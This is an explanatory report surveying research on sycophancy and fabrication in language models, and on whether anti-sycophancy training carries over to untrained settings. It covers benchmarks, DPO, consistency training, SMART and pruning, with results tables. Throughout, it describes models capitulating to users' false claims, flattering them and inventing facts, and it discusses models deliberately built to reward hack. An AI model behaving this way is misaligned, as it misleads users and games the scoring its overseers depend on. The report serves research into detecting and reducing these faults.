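# Training Language Models Out of Sycophancy and Fabrication: Does the Improvement Carry Over to Untrained Situations?

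## Sycophancy, fabrication and what a held-out test measures

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further to work as an assistant that answers questions, comments on drafts, summarises documents and gives advice. These assistants tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. They also tend to state things they have no basis for, which most papers call hallucination and this report calls fabrication.

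A common remedy for sycophancy and fabrication is targeted training, which means further training an existing model on data built to change one behaviour. The datasets are often small, and much of their text comes from templates or another language model. Wei and colleagues (2023) used synthetic examples to train models to judge a claim independently of the user's opinion of it. The harder question is whether the improvement also appears on a held-out test, which uses material absent from training. How much such a test can establish depends on how different its material is from the training data and how small a change it can detect.

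### Two faults and their kinds

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020. GPT-4 correctly answered China. The user said this did not seem right and asked whether the model was sure, but offered no evidence. GPT-4 apologised, cited figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and named India instead. This is sycophancy, a shift in a model's answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear, without a good reason.

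The words "without a good reason" matter because changing a wrong answer to the right one after receiving real evidence is warranted updating. If the user had pasted in real production figures showing that China was the wrong answer, the model would have been right to change it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction by labelling each user claim for validity and counting agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction. A test that doesn't make this distinction gives its highest score to a model that always disagrees, and training against it risks overcorrection, in which the model rejects correct claims.

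Fabrication means stating content that neither the supplied text nor the model's knowledge supports, where "knowledge" means only what the model can reliably reproduce from its training. In the standard example, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the dates in the day-month order the prompt asked for), but his birthday is in autumn.

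Researchers distinguish several forms of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as shifting from correcting a verifiably false claim to accepting it, and opinion sycophancy as shifting from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view as the model's own. Feedback sycophancy concerns judgements of quality. When Sharma and colleagues had assistants comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, the comments were more positive if the user claimed to have written the piece or to like it, and more negative if the user disliked it. Social sycophancy protects the user's self-image, for example by reassuring someone who has behaved badly and asked for advice.

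What counts as fabrication depends on whether the user supplies a source. When a user asks for a summary of a document, any detail that the document does not support is a fabrication, even if it is true. When the user supplies nothing, the model draws on memory, and a fabrication is a false claim about the world. Models are more likely to make up facts about concepts that are rarer in the training text, according to the review of earlier work in *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built from concepts that do not exist. Invented concepts are convenient for testing because no true description of them is possible. The proper response to a question about one is abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Over-abstention is doing the same on questions the model could have answered.

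### The main benchmarks for sycophancy

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on the three benchmarks that recur in this literature.

The oldest test comes from Perez and colleagues (2022). In each item, the user gives a short biography and some core beliefs, then asks a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or natural language processing research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. A score of 50% is neutral because the model agreed and disagreed with users equally often.

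SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to pushback after they have answered. It puts 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical questions to each model, then sends rebuttals of rising force: a simple objection, an appeal to the speaker's standing, a justification, and a citation. It reports the regressive rate, a flip rate that measures the share of initially correct answers the model changes to wrong ones under this pressure. This rate excludes changes from wrong to right, because they are not clearly errors.

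ELEPHANT (Cheng et al., 2025) tests for social sycophancy, using prompts that don't need a correct answer. It contains about 3,000 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judged the poster to be in the wrong, and a set of loaded statements. A judge model marks whether the reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the question's premise without challenge. The benchmark also includes pairs of prompts that describe the same dispute from each party's side, and a model fails the pair if it absolves both.

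### Three methods of further training

Every assistant begins with pretraining, a long stage of next-word prediction that produces a base model. Post-training comes next, and nearly all of it uses one of three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with target answers. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each target more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does this whether or not the model could have produced the target unaided. A dataset for reducing sycophancy would pair a user's mistaken opinion with a target that states the truth.

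Preference training uses pairs of answers to one prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the common version, the quantity that training pushes up is

log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. Since only the difference between the two answers counts, the model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen side from the rejected side, intended or not. If the truthful answers also happen to be the longer ones, it learns length as well.

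Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of prepared ones. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. GRPO, a popular variant, rates each answer against the others for the same prompt. The scorer may be a checker that compares the final answer with a known solution, or another language model applying a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is a preference model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

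### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma and colleagues gave the explanation that dominated for some years, which is that people like to be told they are right and training on their judgements passes this preference on to the model. They took 15,000 answer pairs from a dataset that Anthropic had collected, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model of which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured a polished sycophantic answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually chose the correction when it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic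 answer in 45% of cases. The paper also found that sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 began, which later accounts often left out.

Yang and colleagues followed up on this in three families of open models whose developers publish every training stage. The table gives the models' scores in percent; higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
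|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (regressive) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinion) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
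| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and after SFT the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. The authors conclude that preferences are a secondary cause. They also give a caveat that weakens this conclusion somewhat. Frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, so human preferences may have influenced the models before the preference training stage.

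The table also shows that, between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, the SycEval score fell in every family while the other two scores rose in every family, mostly by a wide margin. Anyone who used only one of the three measures would have reported a clear trend, but its direction would have depended on which measure they used.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer the best explanation so far of why studies disagree. They separate two behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five lineages. The first is deference to a claim included in the prompt with the question. Every base model showed it, and already gave a professor's claim more weight than that of a stranger with a bad record. The second is capitulation, dropping an answer after the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when asked only "Are you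 sure?", while every post-trained model dropped them more often than its base did, a change already present after SFT. The high SycEval scores of base models in the table are consistent with this result because SycEval's rebuttals are more than bare objections. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a different answer, the Llama 3.1 base model, from which Tülu 3 descends, gave way on about half of its items, close to its 59% on SycEval.

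Preference training can also increase sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured flips on multiple-choice questions and found that the DPO stage raised OLMo 3 7B's flip rate from 12% to 32%. The DPO data contained no visible sycophancy. Much of it paired a chosen answer from a large model with a rejected answer from a small one, and the large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on that part alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers gave 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the DPO increase. So the difference between the chosen and rejected answers carried the habit over, much as one would expect from the DPO formula.

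Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human judgements in three preference datasets. The chosen answer was the more agreeable one only slightly more often than it was the less agreeable one, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often the agreement was warranted. Together, these studies make it hard to identify a single cause. The training recipe and the form of sycophancy both matter, and a remedy aimed only at human preference data would miss a good part of the cause.

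### Where fabrication comes from

Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication first to pretraining, and their argument holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model can spell unfamiliar words correctly because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. A model that has not seen the date cannot distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates that look just as plausible. The researchers use the model as a yes/no classifier of valid statements and prove that its rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying. This implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

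Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain, but the usual grading rewards guessing instead. A right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, so it beats abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would beat abstaining on average only when *p* exceeded one half.

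The further training can also cause fabrication. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small models on a mixture of facts they already had and facts they lacked. They tracked accuracy on other facts that the models already had but that were not in the training set. In their main model, this accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It did not fall when the training set contained only familiar facts. The main reason seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to give the wrong country for real cities such as Milan. By contrast, learning even a million new facts about random identifier codes did almost no harm.

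Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a similar leak in reinforcement learning. Models that reason at length before answering often write false statements along the way, and a scorer that checks only the final answer rewards the whole text when that answer is right. Across six open models, recall of false statements from rewarded text rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for those that had earned no reward. The models retained statements they had taken back within the same reasoning almost as well as the rest. They also became about 7% less likely to abstain on the topics of those statements. Atmakuru and Goyal measured recall with multiple-choice questions, and they warn that this is not the rate of falsehoods in ordinary writing. The result is still relevant to any attempt to cure fabrication with reinforcement learning.

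### Four distances of held-out test

After training a model against sycophancy or fabrication, the nearest test of how far the improvement reaches uses new items of the same kind. Kaplan and colleagues used such a test, with the same types of question (the capital of a state, the language of a book) about different subjects, although their purpose was to detect damage. For targeted training, passing on new items shows that the model did not simply memorize the answers in its training data, but not whether the training changes its behavior in other formats.

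Testing on new wording moves a little further from the training data. Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 questions under 11 different challenges, some mild and some as blunt as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the challenges differed in how many answers they overturned. A developer who had trained on one of these could test on the other ten, and passing would show that the improvement does not depend on a particular phrase. However, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints of 30 model lineages and found that sycophancy under different wordings of the same kind of pressure mostly rises and falls together. If they are right, passing such a test is a modest achievement.

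A new subject or task is a harder test. For example, someone might train a model on political opinions and test it on philosophical ones. Sycophancy can change on one subject without changing on another. On the Perez benchmark, SFT raised Tülu 3's overall score by nearly 13 points while its agreement with users on philosophy hardly changed, and philosophy then accounted for most of the rise under DPO. If training on politics also reduced sycophancy on philosophy, that would suggest the model had learned something general about how a user's view should affect an answer, rather than just which positions to take on a few political questions.

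The test furthest from the training situations changes the form of the behaviour, for example from factual claims to opinions, or from opinions stated in the prompt to objections raised afterwards. Baez and colleagues studied this with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). They trained a probe to tell sycophantic replies from others in factual conversations, then applied it to conversations about opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Google's Gemma 3 and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Meta's Llama 3.1. A change that reaches both forms in Gemma might therefore reach only one in Llama. Passing this kind of test is the strongest evidence that training altered something the forms have in common, which is also why it is the hardest to pass.

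Tests often resemble the training data more than their names imply, usually because they share templates. Yang and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction, the average difference in activations between sycophantic and other answers, from the Perez items. They computed another from a dataset with the same persona-and-opinion format but no items in common. The two directions had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. (Adding such a direction to the activations, which is called steering, also raised sycophancy in free-form replies, strongly in two models and hardly at all in OLMo 3.) Baez and colleagues, comparing factual with opinion sycophancy, got 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. These figures come from different models and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a new dataset in an old template adds little. A model could learn to pick whichever option the biography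 does not point to, and it would then do well on new items and subjects in that template without any better judgement.

Shared sources are easier to miss. Sharma and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both took questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, and Huang and Cai derived their factual claims from it. A training set built from TruthfulQA would overlap with all three, whatever the format, and some of the apparent transfer would come from the model having learned the answers in training. Comparing prompts word for word will not catch this, so the facts themselves have to be compared.

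### Sizing an effect

Suppose a model matches the user's view on 80% of two-option opinion questions before training and 72% after, where chance is 50%. The rate has fallen by 8 percentage points, which is 10% of the original rate and about 27% of the original 30-point excess over chance. All three figures are correct, and a paper's abstract may report any of them. The 27% figure best measures how much sycophancy has gone, provided that 50% is the neutral score. That holds if the users in the test are evenly divided, because a model with fixed opinions would then match half of them. If most of the users hold the view that the model would give anyway, the neutral score is higher than 50%.

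Flip rates also need a baseline, which is rarely zero. Huang and Cai planted a verdict in the conversation and had the user add a remark that applied no pressure. The probability of a flip was still 0.46 on average at an early stage of OLMo 3's training. They therefore subtracted this baseline and reported only the extra flips that pressure produced.

A flip rate also combines two quantities, which Yao and colleagues call the gap and the push. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the user's suggestion before the user speaks, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Post-training made the gap two to twenty times as large while the push stayed about the same, so the models flipped less often in a single turn. A lower flip rate after targeted training may therefore mean only that the gap has grown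 for all the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

The number of items also limits which changes a test can detect. If the invented model answers 100 questions before training and a different 100 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way at the 95% level, so a fall of 8 points is compatible with no change. With so few items, a developer can expect to detect only large effects, such as a fall from 80% to 62%. Detecting the 8-point fall four times out of five would take roughly 440 questions before training and another 440 after. Using the same 100 questions both times can help a good deal, depending on how individual answers change. If eight answers stopped matching the user and none began to, chance is an unlikely explanation. If fourteen stopped and six began, the net change is still eight points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven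 about one time in nine. A test of 100 items is also too small to measure rare failures, because a model that fails none of them may still have a true failure rate of up to 3%.

Grading also introduces errors. The automatic grader of Bhattacharjee and colleagues disagreed with the majority of human raters on 24 of 299 answers, about 8%. If such errors are equally common before and after training, they make a real difference look smaller. But if training changes the style of the answers, the grader may react to the style, and adding test items will not correct this.

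A large number of conversations also doesn't always mean much independent evidence. Blank and colleagues ran 11,000 conversations for each model, using 1,000 questions and 11 challenges. That is ample for comparing models on those challenges, but for predicting the effect of a twelfth challenge, the sample size is closer to 11.

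## Whether less sycophancy in one setting means less in others

Training against sycophancy usually relies on one kind of exchange, such as a multiple-choice question with the user's guess attached. Users put pressure on assistants in many other ways, so the value of the training depends on how well its effect extends to those situations. There is fairly good evidence that a reduction in sycophancy carries over to new questions and subjects, but new forms of pressure often undo part of it. A model that gets better at resisting false claims may still flatter its users as much as before.

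### How consistency training works

To train a model to judge a claim independently of the user's opinion, as Wei and colleagues did, researchers need claims whose truth they already know. Consistency training needs no answer key because it trains the model on its own replies. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes the method. The researchers first ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4", and save its reply. They then write a second version of the prompt in which the user leans towards a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to give the saved reply to this second version.

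The saved reply does not have to be correct. If the model would have picked a wrong option without a suggestion from the user, the training teaches it to keep that option instead of switching to the user's. It learns to answer as though the user had expressed no preference. Consistency training also has a practical advantage because it generates its data again each time, while a fixed dataset goes out of date when developers change their guidelines or when a better model replaces the one that wrote the answers.

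Chua and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training to reduce several biases in models' reasoning, including sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues reused its questions and set-up and added a variant that works on the model's internal activations.

Before training that variant, they checked whether the idea could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, on the plain prompt and recorded its activations, then ran it on the pressured prompt and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. The model avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting a single middle layer raised the figure only to 65%, which suggests that the user's remark influences the answer by several routes through the network.

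Activation consistency training tries to build this overwritten state into the model's parameters. It minimises the average of

‖h(pressured prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at their end. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training, and h₀ for those of the model as it was at the start. When the researchers tried to match every token, the model's behaviour diverged, so they kept to the shared ending. In the example above the user's remark comes first and the question follows, so the training requires the model to process the question as if the remark were not there. The method uses only prompts and never shows the model a reply to imitate.

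### New questions and new subjects

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models on questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, which cover school science, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They then tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions on many academic subjects, with the user suggesting a wrong answer each time. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not follow the suggestion, so higher is better.

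| Model | Before training | Output consistency | Activation consistency | DPO | SFT on an older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

Both forms of consistency training improved all four Gemma models' scores by roughly 10 to 15 points, and the margin of error on each score is about one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with a much better score and gained 3 points from the output version and nothing measurable from the activation version.

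The improvement is in one respect larger than it looks, because even a model that ignored the user completely would sometimes choose the suggested option by getting the question wrong. In the overwriting experiment, Gemma 2 2B chose the suggested option on 14% of questions. If that is about the lowest rate this model can reach, output consistency training removed 13 of about 37 points of avoidable sycophancy, or about a third. That reduction is useful, but it leaves most of the sycophancy in place.

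The last two columns show how much the training method matters. For DPO, the researchers used the reply to the plain prompt as the chosen answer and the reply to the pressured prompt as the rejected one. This gave the best result on the smallest model, but on Gemini it raised the share of questions on which the model followed the user from 14% to 27%. The other comparison, fine-tuning on answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for the study by Chua and colleagues, lowered Gemini's accuracy on MMLU questions with no user opinion attached from 90.3% to 66.4%. Output consistency training lowered it by about one point.

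The two forms of consistency training reached similar scores in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both during training on Gemma 3 4B, the output version moved the activations for plain and pressured prompts further apart, while the activation version barely raised the probability of the saved replies. Two models with the same MMLU score could therefore behave differently on material less like the training data.

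MMLU is fairly close to that training data. The subjects differ, but the questions are still multiple-choice and the user still applies pressure by naming a preferred option. The result is therefore good evidence that the reduction does not depend on particular questions or on school science, but it doesn't show what would happen if the user argued, complained or asked for an opinion on a poem.

### Models that are sycophantic to begin with

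Consistency training teaches a model to behave on pressured prompts as it does on plain ones, which is only desirable if its behaviour on plain prompts is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledged that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

The researchers first deliberately made open models misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned the models on problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In this training data, the user was always right and the model always confirmed the answer. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers, and the researchers dropped the runs in which this did not happen. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models and measured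 the change.

Activation consistency training raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. The output version raised it by 10.0 points on average and lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, a split that chance could easily produce. The other five methods train the model on its own answers to new questions after filtering, scoring or rewriting them, for instance by keeping the answer in which the model is most confident. Only a quarter of 174 runs on the sycophantic models reduced sycophancy.

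As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own answers without selecting or rewriting them. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points), but it rose 7.8 points with a method that had the model revise its draft before training on it. For these five methods, the increase in sycophancy seems to come from selecting or rewriting the answers.

The conflict with the Google DeepMind results is smaller than it first appears. Africa and Mani attribute it to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually answered plain prompts without sycophancy, while Africa and Mani's models often produced sycophantic text even there. This is surprising, because a plain prompt such as "find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21" contains no claim to agree with. They noticed that the sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which perhaps carried over into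 the plain answers. The effect of consistency training also depended heavily on ordinary post-training. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models, compared with an average change of −0.2 in the assistant versions.

The same study gives a reason not to treat sycophancy as a stand-in for other misbehaviour. Africa and Mani also built models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. Activation consistency training lowered reward hacking in these models by 55.2 points, and the output version lowered it by 48.5. Africa and Mani argue that reward hacking varies greatly from one answer to the next, so training a model to agree with itself reduces it, while sycophancy is consistent, so the same training reinforces it. In support, they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts and found about ten times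 as much divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

These were artificial models with a deliberately added fault, and language models did much of the grading, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for deployed assistants. Either way, it is sensible for developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before they apply consistency training, and to test for it again afterwards.

### New wording, new data and a different point of attack

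Another route to wider transfer is to train the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMART, a method that does this. It targets the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues separated, giving in to an objection and deferring to a claim in the prompt.

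SMART has two stages. In the first, the model searches for good lines of reasoning. Starting from the user's message, it writes several possible next steps, extends the more promising ones and so builds a tree. Where the model is unsure how to go on, the search opens more branches. The rule is to try the smallest set of next tokens whose probabilities add up to more than 0.9, which is a short list when the model is confident and a long one when it is not. Each step earns a progress reward,

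r = H(before the step) − H(after the step),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the model is torn equally between two answers, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If a step of reasoning moves it to 90% against 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the step earns 0.53, before the researchers rescale the rewards. A complete line of reasoning earns a further reward if its final answer is correct. In the second stage, reinforcement learning uses these stored lines of reasoning and their rewards to update the model.

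A weakness of the progress reward is that entropy falls just as much when the model becomes certain of a wrong answer, so the reward for the final answer has to steer training toward correct answers.

SMART worked very well on the kind of material the models were trained on. Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model from 2023, answered 55.6% of questions correctly when left alone and 12.4% after a user challenged it. After SMART training, it answered 51.6% correctly under the same challenge. The trained models also still accepted most correct suggestions from users.

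Beigi and colleagues then tested transfer, for Llama 2 only. The mildest change was to the wording of the user's challenge, from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" in training to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect" in the test. Accuracy was 38.9% with the new wording, compared with 51.6% with the training wording and 12.4% for the untrained model. If the untrained model would have done about as badly with the new wording, changing one sentence removed roughly a third of the gain. Huang and Cai's finding that sycophancy under different wordings mostly rises and falls together would suggest a smaller loss.

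Training against deference carried over less well to capitulation than the reverse. A model trained only against deference reached 31.6% on capitulation, a gain about half as large as direct training gave. A model trained only against capitulation reached 35.2% on deference, up from 6.8%. It is uncertain how much of the gain was lost in this second case, because the published results contain an error. They give the directly trained model's score as 48.4% and its gain over 6.8% as 31.6 points, which are inconsistent. If the score is right, about a third of the gain failed to carry over. If the gain is right, only a tenth did. The researchers also trained on one collection of user errors and tested on another, and got 24.5% in one direction and 37.8% in the other.

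Other methods transferred much worse. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, raised accuracy on the original challenge to 36.6%, but the model scored 16.7% when the challenge was reworded. Most of what it learned seems to have been tied to a particular phrase. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data like Wei and colleagues' scored 8.2% on capitulation, below the untrained model. When Beigi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on SMART's own stored reasoning, the five transfer scores ranged from 23.9% to 32.6%. Reinforcement learning on the same material added 0.6 to 9.0 points. So a good part of the transfer came from the quality of the reasoning in the data, whichever training method was used.

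All the transfer figures come from one small, now old model that initially gave in to nearly every challenge. Modern assistants start out giving in less often, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on MMLU, so they have less room to improve. How the methods rank is probably more informative than their scores.

### From false claims to flattery

Capitulation and deference differ, but in these tests both concern questions with a correct answer. Flattering feedback and excessive reassurance are less similar to them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured whether an intervention on factual sycophancy also changes these two behaviours. The intervention was pruning, which sets some of a model's weights (its individual parameters) to zero. The study can show which behaviours depend on the same small set of parameters, but not how far a fine-tuned model would generalise,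 because pruning is not training.

To choose the weights, the researchers collected 512 cases in which a model had answered a question correctly on its own and then yielded to a user. For each weight w they calculated

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a given reply unlikely. The product estimates how much less likely the sycophantic reply would become if w were zero. They made a similar estimate on 512 ordinary question-answer and instruction-following examples, and protected the weights that mattered most there. Of the rest, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, out of billions.

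They selected these weights using two question sets, ARC and CommonsenseQA, then tested the pruned models on OpenBookQA, which they had not used for selection. They also varied how the user applied pressure. The figures below are percentages. The first six rows are flip rates, and the last two measure inflated praise and social sycophancy. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Qwen 2.5 7B, pruned |
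|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| New dataset, same wording | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| New dataset, more natural wording | 56.5 | 38.6 | 54.7 | 33.6 |
| New dataset, user hopes for an answer | 65.8 | 45.2 | 82.6 | 56.4 |
| New dataset, user pushes back afterwards | 83.0 | 50.6 | 35.6 | 13.6 |
| New dataset, user offers a rationale | 89.6 | 58.8 | 76.8 | 47.0 |
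| Positivity of feedback | 49.4 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 47.9 |
| ELEPHANT, open-ended questions | 93.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 94.7 |

The reduction carried over well across types of factual sycophancy. Llama's flip rate fell by 31% to 39% of its original value in each of the first six rows, even when the user said only that a certain answer would please them, a form of pressure absent from the selection data. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size did not change the flip rate. The most resistant case was a user who offered a rationale, such as that the wording of the question ruled out the other options. In that case, the pruned Llama still gave way more than half the time.

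The reduction in sycophancy did not carry over to feedback. The pruned Llama was about as positive about mathematical solutions, arguments and poems as the original, scoring 49.9% against the original's 49.4%. Qwen's feedback score went up. Scores on ELEPHANT changed by a point or two.

These last tests are less precise than the others. The published percentages are consistent with samples of only 22 arguments and 28 poems, and random pruning, which should have had no effect, moved Llama's feedback score by 5 points. The tests could therefore have missed a small effect, but they would probably have shown a fall of a third, like the one in the flip rates. Inflated praise can be reduced in these models. Llama's feedback score fell to 25.3% with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that warned against sycophancy. The same prompt did not lower its ELEPHANT scores,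 which again suggests that the different kinds of sycophancy do not change together.

Shapira and colleagues' account of factual sycophancy helps to explain where the reduction ended. They see this sycophancy as a failure of in-context updating, the ordinary process by which a model revises an answer using information in the conversation. If so, the user's approval has little to do with it. They tested this on four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic by attaching the same false claim to different speakers. The models also followed the claim when it came from a third party, and did so far more often when it came from an expert or a textbook. In another experiment, they told the models that the answer would be seen only by an independent grader, not the user. The user's wrong suggestion influenced the answers about as strongly as before.

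As this account predicts, pruning the weights also weakened the models' response to reliable sources, including sources that were correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so a third is a substantial but partial overlap.

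If a model resists false claims because it gives less weight to claims in the conversation, there is no reason to expect it to praise weak poems less, since that praise involves no competing claim. Training could in principle do better than pruning, because it can change how a model uses its parameters as well as switch some off. But a developer who trains a model on disputed facts in the hope of franker feedback is relying on a connection that this study tested for and did not find.

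### Why the kinds may come apart

The division between kinds of sycophancy can differ from model to model. Baez and colleagues' probes transferred well between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B but poorly in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it, so they also steered the models with the direction for one kind of sycophancy and measured the effect on the other.

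In Gemma, either direction, factual or opinion, changed the rates of both kinds of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths tested. In Llama, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59. Using each direction on the other kind reduced these effects to 11 and 19 points. The two kinds were therefore not wholly separate in Llama, but much of the effect did not carry over from one to the other.

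Baez and colleagues then tried to exploit the difference. When they steered Llama with one direction computed from both kinds of example, the lowest rates they could reach without spoiling the replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two directions, each at its own strength, they reached 9% and 7%. This suggests that a training dataset for a model like Llama should contain both kinds of example. However, steering acts on a finished model, and fine-tuning might merge the two kinds of sycophancy even if they start out separate. The result is therefore a reason to build and test such a dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that the dataset would work.

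The comparison has limits. The researchers matched the two sets of conversations for topic, length and phrasing, but they warn that subtle differences probably remain, which a probe or steering direction can pick up. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 88% of a sample. Still, the probes, the steering and a separate plot of the activations all supported the same conclusion, and Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the two models in which pruning did not affect sycophancy in feedback.

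### How an induced habit spreads

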